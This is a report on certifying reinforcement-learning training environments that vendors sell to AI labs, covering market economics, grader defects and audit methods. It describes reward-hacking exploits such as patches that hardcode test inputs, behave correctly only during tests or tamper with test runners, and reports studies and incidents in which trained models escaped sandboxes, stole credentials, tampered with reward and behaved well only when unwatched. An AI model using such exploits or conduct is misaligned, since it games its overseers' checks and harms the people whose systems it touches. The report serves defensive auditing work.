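# Independent certification of reinforcement learning environments sold to AI labs

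## What labs buy, and why its quality is hard to see

AI labs train large models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts take place in training environments, which are software imitations of work settings (a code repository, a web shop, a spreadsheet) that come with tasks and automatic graders. Labs build some environments themselves and buy others from outside vendors, in a trade that has grown fast since 2025. They have few ways to judge a purchased environment before training on it, and a defective one can cost them far more than its purchase price. An independent certifier would inspect an environment and tell buyers something about its quality.

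### From instruction to reward

A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a grader. In an invented but ordinary coding task, the starting state is a copy of a calendar program from just before its programmers fixed a bug. The function that adds a year to a date crashes on 29 February. The instruction describes the crash and asks for a repair. The model can open files, edit them and run commands. It finds the function, changes a few lines, tries the result and stops. The grader then runs a set of tests. Some of them failed before the repair and must now pass. The others already passed and must still pass, to check that the repair broke nothing else. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

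A training run makes many attempts at the same task, often 64, and compares them. The algorithm pushes the model towards whatever the successful attempts had in common. If all of them pass or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. Several said that a useful task needs a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

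Software can produce coding tasks in bulk. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a pipeline that began with about 450,000 proposed changes to public code. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks. The human fix serves as the reference solution, so the check establishes that the grader accepts one correct answer. It does not establish whether the grader accepts other correct answers or rejects wrong ones.

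### Two ways a grader goes wrong

A grader can pass wrong work. In the calendar task, suppose the test uses 29 February 2024. A model can add a line that returns the expected answer for that date and leave the bug in place for every other leap year. The tests pass and the reward is 1. Earning the reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and the particular trick is an exploit. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has experience of reinforcement learning on Google's Gemini models, gives a similar example from customer support. If the reward depends on a ticket's status changing to "resolved", the model learns to click "resolve" whether or not the customer's problem is solved. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain about models that look up later versions of the code, which already contain the answer.

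A grader can also reject correct work. For example, the model might repair the calendar properly but fail a test because it worded an error message differently from the original programmer. Other parts of the environment may also be faulty. Auriel W describes a simulated sales database that returns stale records under load. The model makes sensible decisions based on wrong information, loses reward for them, and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

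The second error can make the first worse. If a grader rejects every honest solution, only rollouts that cheat get any reward, so the algorithm can reinforce only cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Claude's developer Anthropic, lists environments that a model cannot solve without cheating among the disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behaviour. Careful public scrutiny does not reliably remove such faults. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of coding tasks long used to evaluate models. Checkers examined 138 of its tasks and found substantive problems in 59.4% of them, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about the data trade by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu.

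### The market

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies founded to sell environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older suppliers of human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now sell environments as well. Four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, according to an industry count that Lawfare cites. Cai (2026) reports in a conference talk, *State of Data*, that labs spread their orders over 20 to 30 vendors because they doubt that any one of them can keep up quality as volume grows. Both figures can be right if most of the vendors are very small.

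| Product or term | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; in rare cases $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with one vendor | often six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive sale to one lab | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |
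| Record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan | Huxiu |
| Full record of a work process (China) | about 10,000 yuan | Huxiu |

The Chinese prices, from November 2026, are the most recent, but they are for recordings of work, so they are only loosely comparable to prices for tasks that come with a grader. At seven yuan to the dollar, the highest is about $1,400, which is within the American price range for a task. Total spending is less certain. Barber and Denain repeat a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Lawfare now refers to spending of billions a year across the labs.

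According to Kourabi and Patel, most vendors keep their code closed and sell under exclusive contracts, so usually only one customer buys a given environment and no one else outside the vendor sees it. The Information reports that OpenAI buys through a central data team, but that at some other firms individual teams or even individual researchers make their own deals.

### Why neither side sees the defects

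A lab's training run is a far harder test of an environment than anything a small vendor is likely to have done. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an exploit turns up once in a thousand attempts. A vendor who tries the task twenty times before shipping it has about a 2% chance of seeing the exploit. If a lab buys a hundred tasks with the same flaw and runs 64 rollouts on each, the chance that at least one of the 6,400 attempts finds the exploit is above 99%. The algorithm then reinforces the attempts that cheated, so the model cheats more often in the next round.

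Vendors seldom hear how training on their environments turned out, because labs guard their training methods. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning at all or to generate model answers for imitation. A vendor in that position cannot learn which of its graders failed, or how.

Some vendors know more about the faults in their environments than they tell buyers. In August 2026 SkyeSharkie, a pseudonymous worker whom a data vendor had just laid off, wrote on X that nearly all of the company's environments were rushed and failed to reflect the software they copied. Staff could mark an environment as faulty, but managers strongly discouraged this because it reduced the volume of data. Staff were supposed to build tasks around the broken parts instead. This is one person's account of one unnamed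 employer, but it fits what buyers describe. Auriel W complains of environments that crash at random and fail under light load, and a lab researcher told Barber and Denain that a large number of the website replicas on offer were buggy and useless.

Labs can't tell from a reward curve whether a model is learning the task or cheating. The reward rises whether the model learns to repair calendars or to recognise the test date. Someone has to read the rollouts to tell the difference, and there are too many to read. Anthropic had automated review of all its environments, but by spring 2026 new ones were arriving faster than its systems could vet them, and in some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

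Chinese labs have begun to judge vendors by results, Huxiu reports. They run ablations, training one model with a vendor's data and one without and comparing the two, and they blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. The test is sensible, but it comes after delivery, uses training compute, and measures only a gain in scores. A hackable environment may also raise scores, particularly if the benchmark has the same weakness. Cai describes suppliers who assemble a difficult benchmark and then sell the data that improves performance on it. Cai also alleges that suppliers routinely pass off staged exercises as records of real work.

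### When buyers pay for the average

Suppose a good task costs $1,200 to build and is worth $2,000 to a lab, while a bad one costs $100 and is worth $200. Half the tasks on offer are good, but labs cannot tell which. The average task is therefore worth $1,100 to a lab, so labs will pay no more than that. At that price, a vendor of good tasks loses $100 on every sale and either leaves the market or lowers their quality, while a vendor of bad tasks makes $1,000 on each. Once labs realise that only bad tasks are left, the price drops to $200. Through this process, which economists call adverse selection, vendors stop building good tasks, even though each would be worth $800 more to a lab than it costs to build.

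With these figures, good vendors can stay in the market only if at least 56% of tasks are good, the share at which the average task is worth $1,200. If a bad task costs the lab $1,000 in ruined training instead of being worth $200, the required share rises to 73%. A certificate for a good task is worth buying only if it costs less than $800, the amount by which the task's value exceeds $1,200.

The market has not collapsed in this way, and it might not, because vendors want repeat orders, labs can drop a supplier, and in-house teams provide a fallback. But the pressure is visible. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed insiders, describes a data order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The workers did the first 5% carefully and padded out the other 95%, so a buyer who inspected only the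 start of the delivery would have been satisfied.

### What a bad environment costs

Training on a task often costs a lab more than buying it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that the computing for one task costs $480 per training run. This assumes 64 rollouts per run, 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per rollout, and $15 per million tokens, the public price of a leading model at the time. If the lab uses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400. By this estimate, a lab that buys a worthless task for $500 loses $2,900.

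The estimate calls for some caution. It projects one year ahead from August 2025, when rollouts of about 100,000 tokens were typical and the same calculation gave $480 for all five runs. It values compute at what a lab could have charged customers for it, which is right only if the lab could have sold the capacity. Its authors also run Mechanize, which sells carefully made, expensive tasks. Still, the estimate would have to be too high by a large factor for the compute cost to be negligible next to a task costing a few hundred dollars.

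Undoing bad training also takes time. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for various defects. Anthropic does not say how many of these came from vendors.

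More troublingly, there is evidence that a model that learns to cheat on tasks also begins to misbehave in other ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversation, but it persisted in more complex tasks.

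Anthropic followed this up at a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026), training a large Claude model on 80 of its real environments. All 80 had either been hacked in an actual training run or failed a quality review. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer system in which it was supposed to work), stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get at an answer key. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons because a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before training on the 80 environments, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

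The trained model behaved well when no grader was apparent, and ordinary alignment tests gave little sign that anything was wrong. The researchers found no sabotage of research this time, so the two studies agree that misbehaviour spreads but differ on some of its forms. The finding is a problem for labs that buy environments, because their checks can miss the damage after training just as they missed the defect before it.

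How far this carries over to normal training is uncertain. A set of 80 hackable environments has a much higher share of defects than a mix in which a tenth have some fault, and nobody has published the share at which the trouble starts. Anthropic suspects that leftover environment defects contributed to incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. One failing in those incidents was that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic later searched its training for the source of this habit and found no single root cause, and the habit did not become more frequent over training. Bad environments are therefore a plausible cause of serious misbehaviour, but not the only one.

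### The pause of 2026

In a post on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks after the security incidents, while it built a monitor for attempts to escape or probe those environments. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the post, but some environments were still waiting for manual review. Axios reported the pause the next day in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

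According to a second story, Anthropic also stopped buying some training data from vendors because the products were so poor. This is hearsay. It comes from the same laid-off worker who described the rushed environments, repeating what unnamed people in the industry had said. Anthropic's post does not mention purchases from vendors. The story may be true, and stopping would be a rational response to the market described above, but nothing public confirms it.

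### Where a certifier would come in

The essay *Minding the Data Quality Gap* compares the trade in training data to a young commodity market with no standard grades, where every buyer must check the wheat for mould themselves. People still do most quality control by checking samples by hand. Older markets spared buyers this work by having someone else inspect the goods.

In this report, a certifier is an independent party that inspects a product and reports on its quality to buyers. A certifier of training environments would look for ways to exploit the graders before a lab trains on the environment, and report what it found. It would need access that both vendors and labs are reluctant to give, and someone would have to pay for the work, quite possibly the vendor whose product is being inspected. The question is whether a certifier could learn enough about an environment, and have enough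 reason to report honestly, for a lab to rely on its findings.

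## How an auditor would test an environment

A task is sound if its grader passes every answer that satisfies the instruction and fails every other answer. This definition comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the data company Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI repaired a widely used set of coding tasks. Because the possible answers are endless, an auditor can't check soundness directly. They can only run a selection of answers through the grader, work out independently which are right, and compare the results. The skill is in choosing answers that are likely to expose a fault.

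Most published audits cover public coding benchmarks because vendors keep their environments closed. Benchmark tasks have the same parts as training tasks, so the same methods should work on training environments, though the defect rates may differ.

### Running the known answer

The test that takes the least effort is the filter described earlier for coding tasks produced in bulk. The auditor checks that the grader returns 1 for the reference solution and 0 for the untouched program. All 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired set meet both conditions.

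This is a low standard. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set a higher one in *Veritas* because they needed trustworthy graders to compare with automatically written ones. They deleted single checks from a grader to see whether the verdict on any trial answer changed. If no verdict changes, the trial answers don't test that check. They also ran graders three times on the same answer to find verdicts that depend on timing or chance.

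The auditor should also check where grading takes place. If the tests run in the workspace the model has just used, the model can tamper with the software that runs them. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks by such tampering, without solving any tasks. Dan and colleagues save the model's changes and grade them in a fresh copy of the starting state. Some models had forged a software component that they could not download, and their work passed in their own workspace but failed in the fresh copy.

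### Searching for wrong answers that pass

Next, the auditor asks a model to cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026, last revised in November) gives the most detailed public account of this step. Rajan used the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, except one whose reference solution failed. The attacker was Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. For each task, the model received the bug report, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the answer it must not give. It proposed up to three patches (sets of code changes) meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and rated its confidence in each.

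Rajan ran the 127 patches that the attacker had rated at least 7 out of 10. Of these, 25 passed, covering 14 of the 49 tasks. Some patches recognised the inputs used in the tests and returned stored answers only for those. Others behaved correctly only while a test was running.

On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were the reference solution, so the attacker had fixed the bug despite being told to cheat. An auditor who didn't examine the passing patches would count those tasks as hackable and report a rate of 28.6%.

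### Telling an exploit from a correct answer

Rajan therefore compared every passing patch with the reference solution. A text comparison that ignored spacing and comments removed the exact copies. For the rest, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a short script that fed 6 to 12 inputs to the changed code. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference, to discard inputs whose results differed between runs, and once on each patch. In the calendar task, such a script might add a year to 29 February 2028. The correct fix returns a date, while a patch that handles only 2024 crashes.

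After this check, 11 of the 49 tasks still counted as hackable, a rate of 22.4%. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs, and 35 tasks were hacked in at least one run. The tasks had not changed, so a hackability rate means little unless the auditor names the attacker.

The comparison matters even more when the attacker does not know the right answer. Rajan repeated the three Sonnet 5.5 runs without showing it the 30 lines of the reference. This time 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker knew what to avoid. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the proper repair. Some of the correct fixes may also have come from memory, since these tasks are public and models can recite some of the fixes. The hackability rate in this version was 32.0%, which is probably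 the more relevant figure for training because a model in training does not see the reference either.

Rajan also looked for an easier way to validate an audit, using the published results of 134 coding systems. If weak graders inflate scores, systems should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. They did, by 28.6 percentage points for the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked. But most of that gap arose because hackable tasks are ones that a model can pass at all, honestly or not. Once Rajan allowed for this and pooled the three attacker runs, a modest effect remained (p = 0.014), so score patterns can't replace running the exploits.

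### What graders have already rewarded

A hackability rate describes what a task permits when a model tries to cheat. An auditor with access to old rollouts can also measure how often the grader has rewarded wrong work in practice. SWE-smith, an open collection of coding tasks, includes 5,016 recorded attempts that its makers used to train a coding model. They kept an attempt only if its patch passed the tests.

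Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference solutions. The results differed on at least one input for 61% of the patches, and on an input described in the bug report for 19.4% (169 patches). Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of all the patches tested. It called 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either model's verdict is enough. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference solution did.

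The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another open training set, and 2.3% for a set of rollouts that Nvidia released in October 2026.

| What Rajan examined | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4 attacking | 49 tasks | 22.4% hackable |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 attacking | 49 tasks | 57.8% hackable |
| The same, reference solution withheld | 49 tasks | 32.0% hackable |
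| SWE-Bench Pro V2, after its repair | 100 tasks | 23% hackable |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 112 tasks | 8.0% hackable |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (command-line work) | 62 tasks | 3.2% hackable |
| SWE-smith training data | 873 rewarded patches | 6.9% wrong |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 rewarded patches | 5.4% wrong |
| Nvidia's training data | 384 rewarded patches | 2.3% wrong |

The rates for training data are lower, presumably because the models were mostly trying to do the work. Reinforcement learning could raise them, since it makes any rewarded behaviour more frequent. If 5% of rewarded patches were wrong, the share of tasks open to cheating may therefore be higher than 5%.

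The study's 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. Even if they were a random sample, a measured rate of 22.4% would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%. Models from one family, Claude, carried out the attacks, wrote the comparison scripts and judged the results. A person read the first attacker's passing patches but none of Sonnet 5.5's 179 exploits, and no person labelled any of the training data. The scripts can also miss differences, so the hackability rates are lower bounds for the attackers used.

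Rajan also reports mistakes in the study's first version, which put hackability at 28.6% and counted 9 of 11 tasks as repaired. One mistake was that the repair software loaded the wrong file without giving an error message, so 19 of the 20 exploits it tried to block were not the ones Rajan had confirmed. A certifier's software, like a vendor's, can evidently fail without warning.

### Damaging a correct answer

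A search for exploits finds only those the attacker thinks of. An auditor can also take a correct answer, introduce a known error and check whether the grader still accepts it. This adapts mutation testing, in which software engineers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

Rajan tried this on 40 scientific tasks whose answers are result files. A script made 780 corrupted answers without using a language model, by scaling the reference outputs, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting files short or filling them with a constant. Of the 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong answer. Four accepted results that were off by more than the task's stated precision. One accepted a table missing the main result, because the grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value.

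None of Rajan's ordinary attacks had broken these five graders. A more persistent attacker, with an hour for each task, scored zero on all 61 scientific tasks that it finished, including the tasks for four of these graders. An auditor needs both attacks and mutation, because attackers look for shortcuts, while mutation finds tolerances that are too wide and results that nobody checks.

The method also works for office software. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs in two simulated workplaces. Before the grader ran, an independent check of the stored data established what each edit had done. The graders rejected every run in which the requested work was missing or wrong, but were much worse at detecting unrequested changes. In AppWorld, which imitates everyday phone apps, six runs passed despite repeating a step, for example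 by sending a colleague the same payment request twice. In WorkArena, which uses business software in a browser, all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field passed when the grader ran once at the end.

An attacker would probably never report the duplicate payment request, because it earns the same reward as the correct run. Training would neither encourage the mistake nor correct it. Abrich fixed the two faulty task designs by adding one check to each, on the number of new records. The new graders rejected all six duplicates and still passed every correct run.

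Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the graders' code, so the counts show that the faults exist but don't measure how common they are. The method also requires the vendor to let the auditor reset the environment to the same starting state, control the actions by program, and read the results without going through the grader. The environment must have a working reference solution and a grader that gives the same verdict each time. WorkArena assigned a new serial number to each copy of some tasks, and 27 planned comparisons failed for that reason alone.

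### Looking for correct answers that fail

All of these tests check for wrong answers that pass. An auditor also has to search separately for correct answers that fail, and the easiest place to start is with tasks that good models keep failing. OpenAI did this in the audit behind the 59.4% figure quoted earlier. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

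In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the instruction never mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function with a particular name, so a correct repair under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work beyond what the instruction described. For one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the instruction described only one. Since OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for a model, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task is sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the full 500.

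OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. A parallel review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, in most cases because the tests are too strict or the instructions leave out something the tests require.

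Running strong models on every task reveals faults that reading the tasks does not. Dan and colleagues first had a model compare each instruction with its tests and reference solution, then ran four combinations of model and software on all the tasks and examined the failures. The second step flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed. In one, the instruction led models to report an app's name with its file extension, while the hidden test required the name without it.

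Dan and colleagues checked a corrected instruction by giving it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They accepted the correction only if the engineer's work passed the hidden tests. A model that has seen neither can do the same job more cheaply. Like the model in training, this kind of solver knows only what the instruction says about the task.

### Repairing and retesting

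A certifier could stop at reporting faults, but vendors will want to fix them and have the fixes checked. Fixes written by models are poor when nobody runs them. Rajan had a model write tests to block the exploits found on SWE-bench Verified, then ran the tests on the reference solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct solution. Adding the tests to the grader would have replaced wrongly accepted exploits with wrongly rejected correct solutions.

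A second model's judgment of whether a test works is unreliable. Across four versions of the repair procedure, a judging model classified a test as blocking its exploit 92 times. Rajan could settle 61 of these verdicts by running the test on both the reference and the exploit, and about half of them (31) were right. In the version that did not first run the tests on the reference, the judge marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Models can write good tests if someone runs them and discards the bad ones. When Rajan later kept only tests that the reference passed and the wrong patch failed, the procedure produced a working test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes identified by then in SWE-smith's data.

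*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic cycle of attack and repair that uses three models: a hacker, a fixer and a solver.

1. The solver tries the original task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the procedure drops the task.
2. The hacker tries up to three times to earn the reward without doing the work, using summaries of its failed attempts. If it fails each time, the cycle ends and the task counts as robust against that hacker.
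3. The fixer studies the successful exploit and changes the grader to block it. It can instead rule that the hacker solved the task honestly. After three such rulings in a row, the cycle ends.
4. The solver tries the task under the new grader. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the procedure discards the change and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.
5. The cycle returns to the hacker, for at most ten rounds. The recommended setting gives the hacker white-box access in the first eight rounds and withdraws it for the last two.

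Tasks that share grading software also share fixes, so a defence found on one can protect the others.

Before using the cycle, the researchers had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the graders. They found 323 hackable tasks (16%). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, reports the same number of cheating runs, 3,632, but 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%). The most likely explanation is that the team merged duplicate tasks differently. A certifier would have to set such counting rules in advance.

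The cycle reduced cheating considerably. On one task from KernelBench, which asks models to write fast code for graphics chips, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. All KernelBench tasks share the same grader. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, but that of attacks a model devised itself fell from 39% to 17%. The attacking model was stronger than the one that had repaired the graders.

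At the end of the KernelBench cycle, the grader blocked every attack, but it also blocked every legitimate solution. To save money, the researchers had used the reference solution in place of a solver. The fixer had blocked a standard function that many honest answers rely on, and nobody noticed because the reference solution did not use it. An extra round of edits restored the acceptance rate to 92% for solutions by one model and 98% for those by another, and the known exploits still failed. On Terminal-Bench, where a solver did take part, the share of honest attempts that passed still dropped from 76% to 65%.

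Zeng and colleagues added three safeguards to the hardening process. A reviewer looks for edits that change what the task requires, a replay checks that known good solutions still pass, and a fresh solver attempts the task blind. With these safeguards, 91.2% of honest attempts passed after hardening, compared with 71.2% without them. The blind attempt caught one repair that accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new legitimate one.

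Some tasks cannot be fixed, such as one Zhong and colleagues mention that asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's sealed-off system, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no grader there can check whether the model overwrote the file first.

Fixing the errors that cause correct answers to be rejected can also leave exploits in place. Dan and colleagues repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, concentrating on unclear instructions and faulty grading software. Where the tests were too weak, they removed the task instead of writing new tests, and they removed only 33 for that reason. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired set and found exploits for 23. For another 35, a patch passed the tests, but the comparison could not settle whether it was an exploit. A buyer may therefore learn little about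 exploits from a certificate that covers wrongly rejected answers.

### What the work costs

Finding exploits is cheap. Rajan paid $14.36 in model fees for the three main runs of the stronger attacker and the comparison scripts, or about 30 cents for each of the 49 tasks. The comparisons on training data cost $45.88 for SWE-smith and $26.75 for R2E-Gym. These figures exclude Rajan's time and a few hours of computing. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model fees for all their repairs and tests.

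Human judgement costs more. The 23 engineers who worked for Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. At an assumed $75 an hour, that is about $150 per task, close to the price of the cheapest tasks on the market.

### What execution can settle

An auditor can settle some questions by running code, such as whether an exploit works, but others require judgment. Another auditor with the same files should be able to reproduce the code's results, and a vendor who disputes a finding can run the exploit too.

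| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the reference solution pass, and an empty answer fail? | Run both |
| Does the same answer always earn the same reward? | Run it several times |
| Does a passing answer behave differently from the reference? | Run both on the same inputs |
| Does a new test block an exploit and accept the reference? | Run the test on both |
| Does the difference make the answer wrong? | Judgement |
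| Does the instruction mention everything that the grader requires? | Judgement, helped by a blind attempt |
| Does the environment resemble real work closely enough? | Judgement |
| Does a rubric reward good work? | Judgement |
| Will a model learn anything useful from the task? | A training experiment |

Running the code can show that a patch behaves differently from the reference, but not whether the difference matters, so the hackability rate depends partly on judgment. Rajan's rate of 22.4% counts any difference. The rate drops to 8.2% if only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, and it is 16.3% if a person reads the patches and decides which ones are cheats.

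On DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, this choice seems to explain most of a very large disagreement. *TestJack* (2026) presents a method that writes new tests from a task's requirements, confirms that the reference solution passes them, and runs them on patches that the original grader accepted. The method rejected 34.4% of 4,487 accepted patches across five benchmarks, and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE. Rajan's figure for DeepSWE is 0.9%, or 12 of 1,344 accepted patches. When Rajan ran these patches beside the reference, 40% gave a different result on something that the instruction required, but successive reviews by models dismissed most of the differences as harmless or uncertain. The two studies used different models and attempts, so the comparison is rough, but the rates from running the code were similar (43.5% and 40%), and the almost 50-fold gap appeared only after the model reviews.

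Careful definitions reduce such gaps but do not eliminate them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a human reviewer classified 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed a stricter set of tests. The written definition of a truly wrong program went through four versions, and the share of programs that met it fell from 69% to 48%. Experts do not always agree either. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' labels matched those from the agent-led review in 74% of cases. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

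Assessing quality beyond correctness is even less like a laboratory test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automated grader and would have rejected many of them. Assessing realism also requires human judgment. An auditor can perform the same clicks in a copy of Slack and in the real product and list the differences, but someone who knows the work must decide which differences would teach a model bad habits.

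Many tasks have no exact answer, so a judging model scores responses against a rubric. An auditor can run this judge repeatedly and try to trick it, as with any other grader. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tasks for AI assistants, describes a model that learned during training to fill its answers with complicated code, which confused the judge into passing them. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on style. Experts in the field still need to decide whether the rubric describes good work.

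Someone normally has to read a rollout to decide whether the model cheated, but auditors can sometimes detect cheating automatically. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed the solutions and tests in a marked folder within each of 89 tasks and had the system record any access to them. This method misses any cheating that doesn't involve the planted files.

If a certificate blends the two types of result, the buyer can't tell them apart. The open-source tool *rlenv_audit* checks environments before training and gives each a single score out of 10. The score averages measurements, such as whether the environment loads and how long a rollout takes, with a model's opinion on whether the tasks suit the buyer's purpose. In the tool's sample report, an environment gets 8.5, and no one could tell from that number which part another auditor could reproduce.

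Whether an environment is useful for learning falls outside both types, because finding out takes a training run, and the results may be unexpected. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested whether weak graders harm training on short Python problems, and the difference on new problems was only 0.20 percentage points, according to Rajan. Such a score would not capture the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic saw after training on hackable environments. A certifier also could not easily run the experiment for a buyer, because the result depends on what the buyer's model can already do.

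## Why a certificate holds only for a stated attacker and budget

The phrase "not hackable" has no fixed meaning for an environment. A certificate has to name the attacker, because changing the attacker raised Rajan's rate from 22.4% to 57.8%. It also has to specify what the attacker knew and how many attempts it made.

### What hackability depends on

H(E, M, n, K, R) is the share of tasks in environment E on which model M earns the reward at least once without doing the task. The number of attempts per task is n, and K is the attacker's access, which can range from the instruction alone to the grader's full code. R is the training recipe, which is everything that changes the model between attempts, such as task order, the number of rollouts per task and the learning rate (how far each step moves the model). In an audit the model normally stays the same, so R is empty.

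If a fixed model has probability p of cheating successfully in one attempt at a given task, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. H is the average of this chance over all tasks, so it never falls as n grows.

Hardly any environment would count as "clean" if the word meant that no attacker could exploit it at any budget. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy for a goal can be hacked.

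The attacker's access can matter even more than the choice of attacker. Zeng and colleagues let three models attack the same 102 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol 68.6% and Claude Opus 5 87.3%. When the same models could read the grader's code, they hacked 95.1%, 98.0% and 100%, respectively.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an exploit works once in 100,000 attempts. An audit of 10,000 attempts will find it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%, so the environment will probably pass. A training run of a million rollouts will trigger it at least once with probability above 99.99%.

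| The exploit turns up once in | 100 attempts find it | 10,000 attempts find it | 1,000,000 rollouts find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 attempts | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000,000 attempts | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

At 64 rollouts per task, a million rollouts cover 15,625 tasks. The calculation therefore applies to a flaw that many tasks share, such as one in their grading software. An equally rare flaw in a single task would matter little, because it would have only a 0.06% chance of appearing in 64 rollouts.

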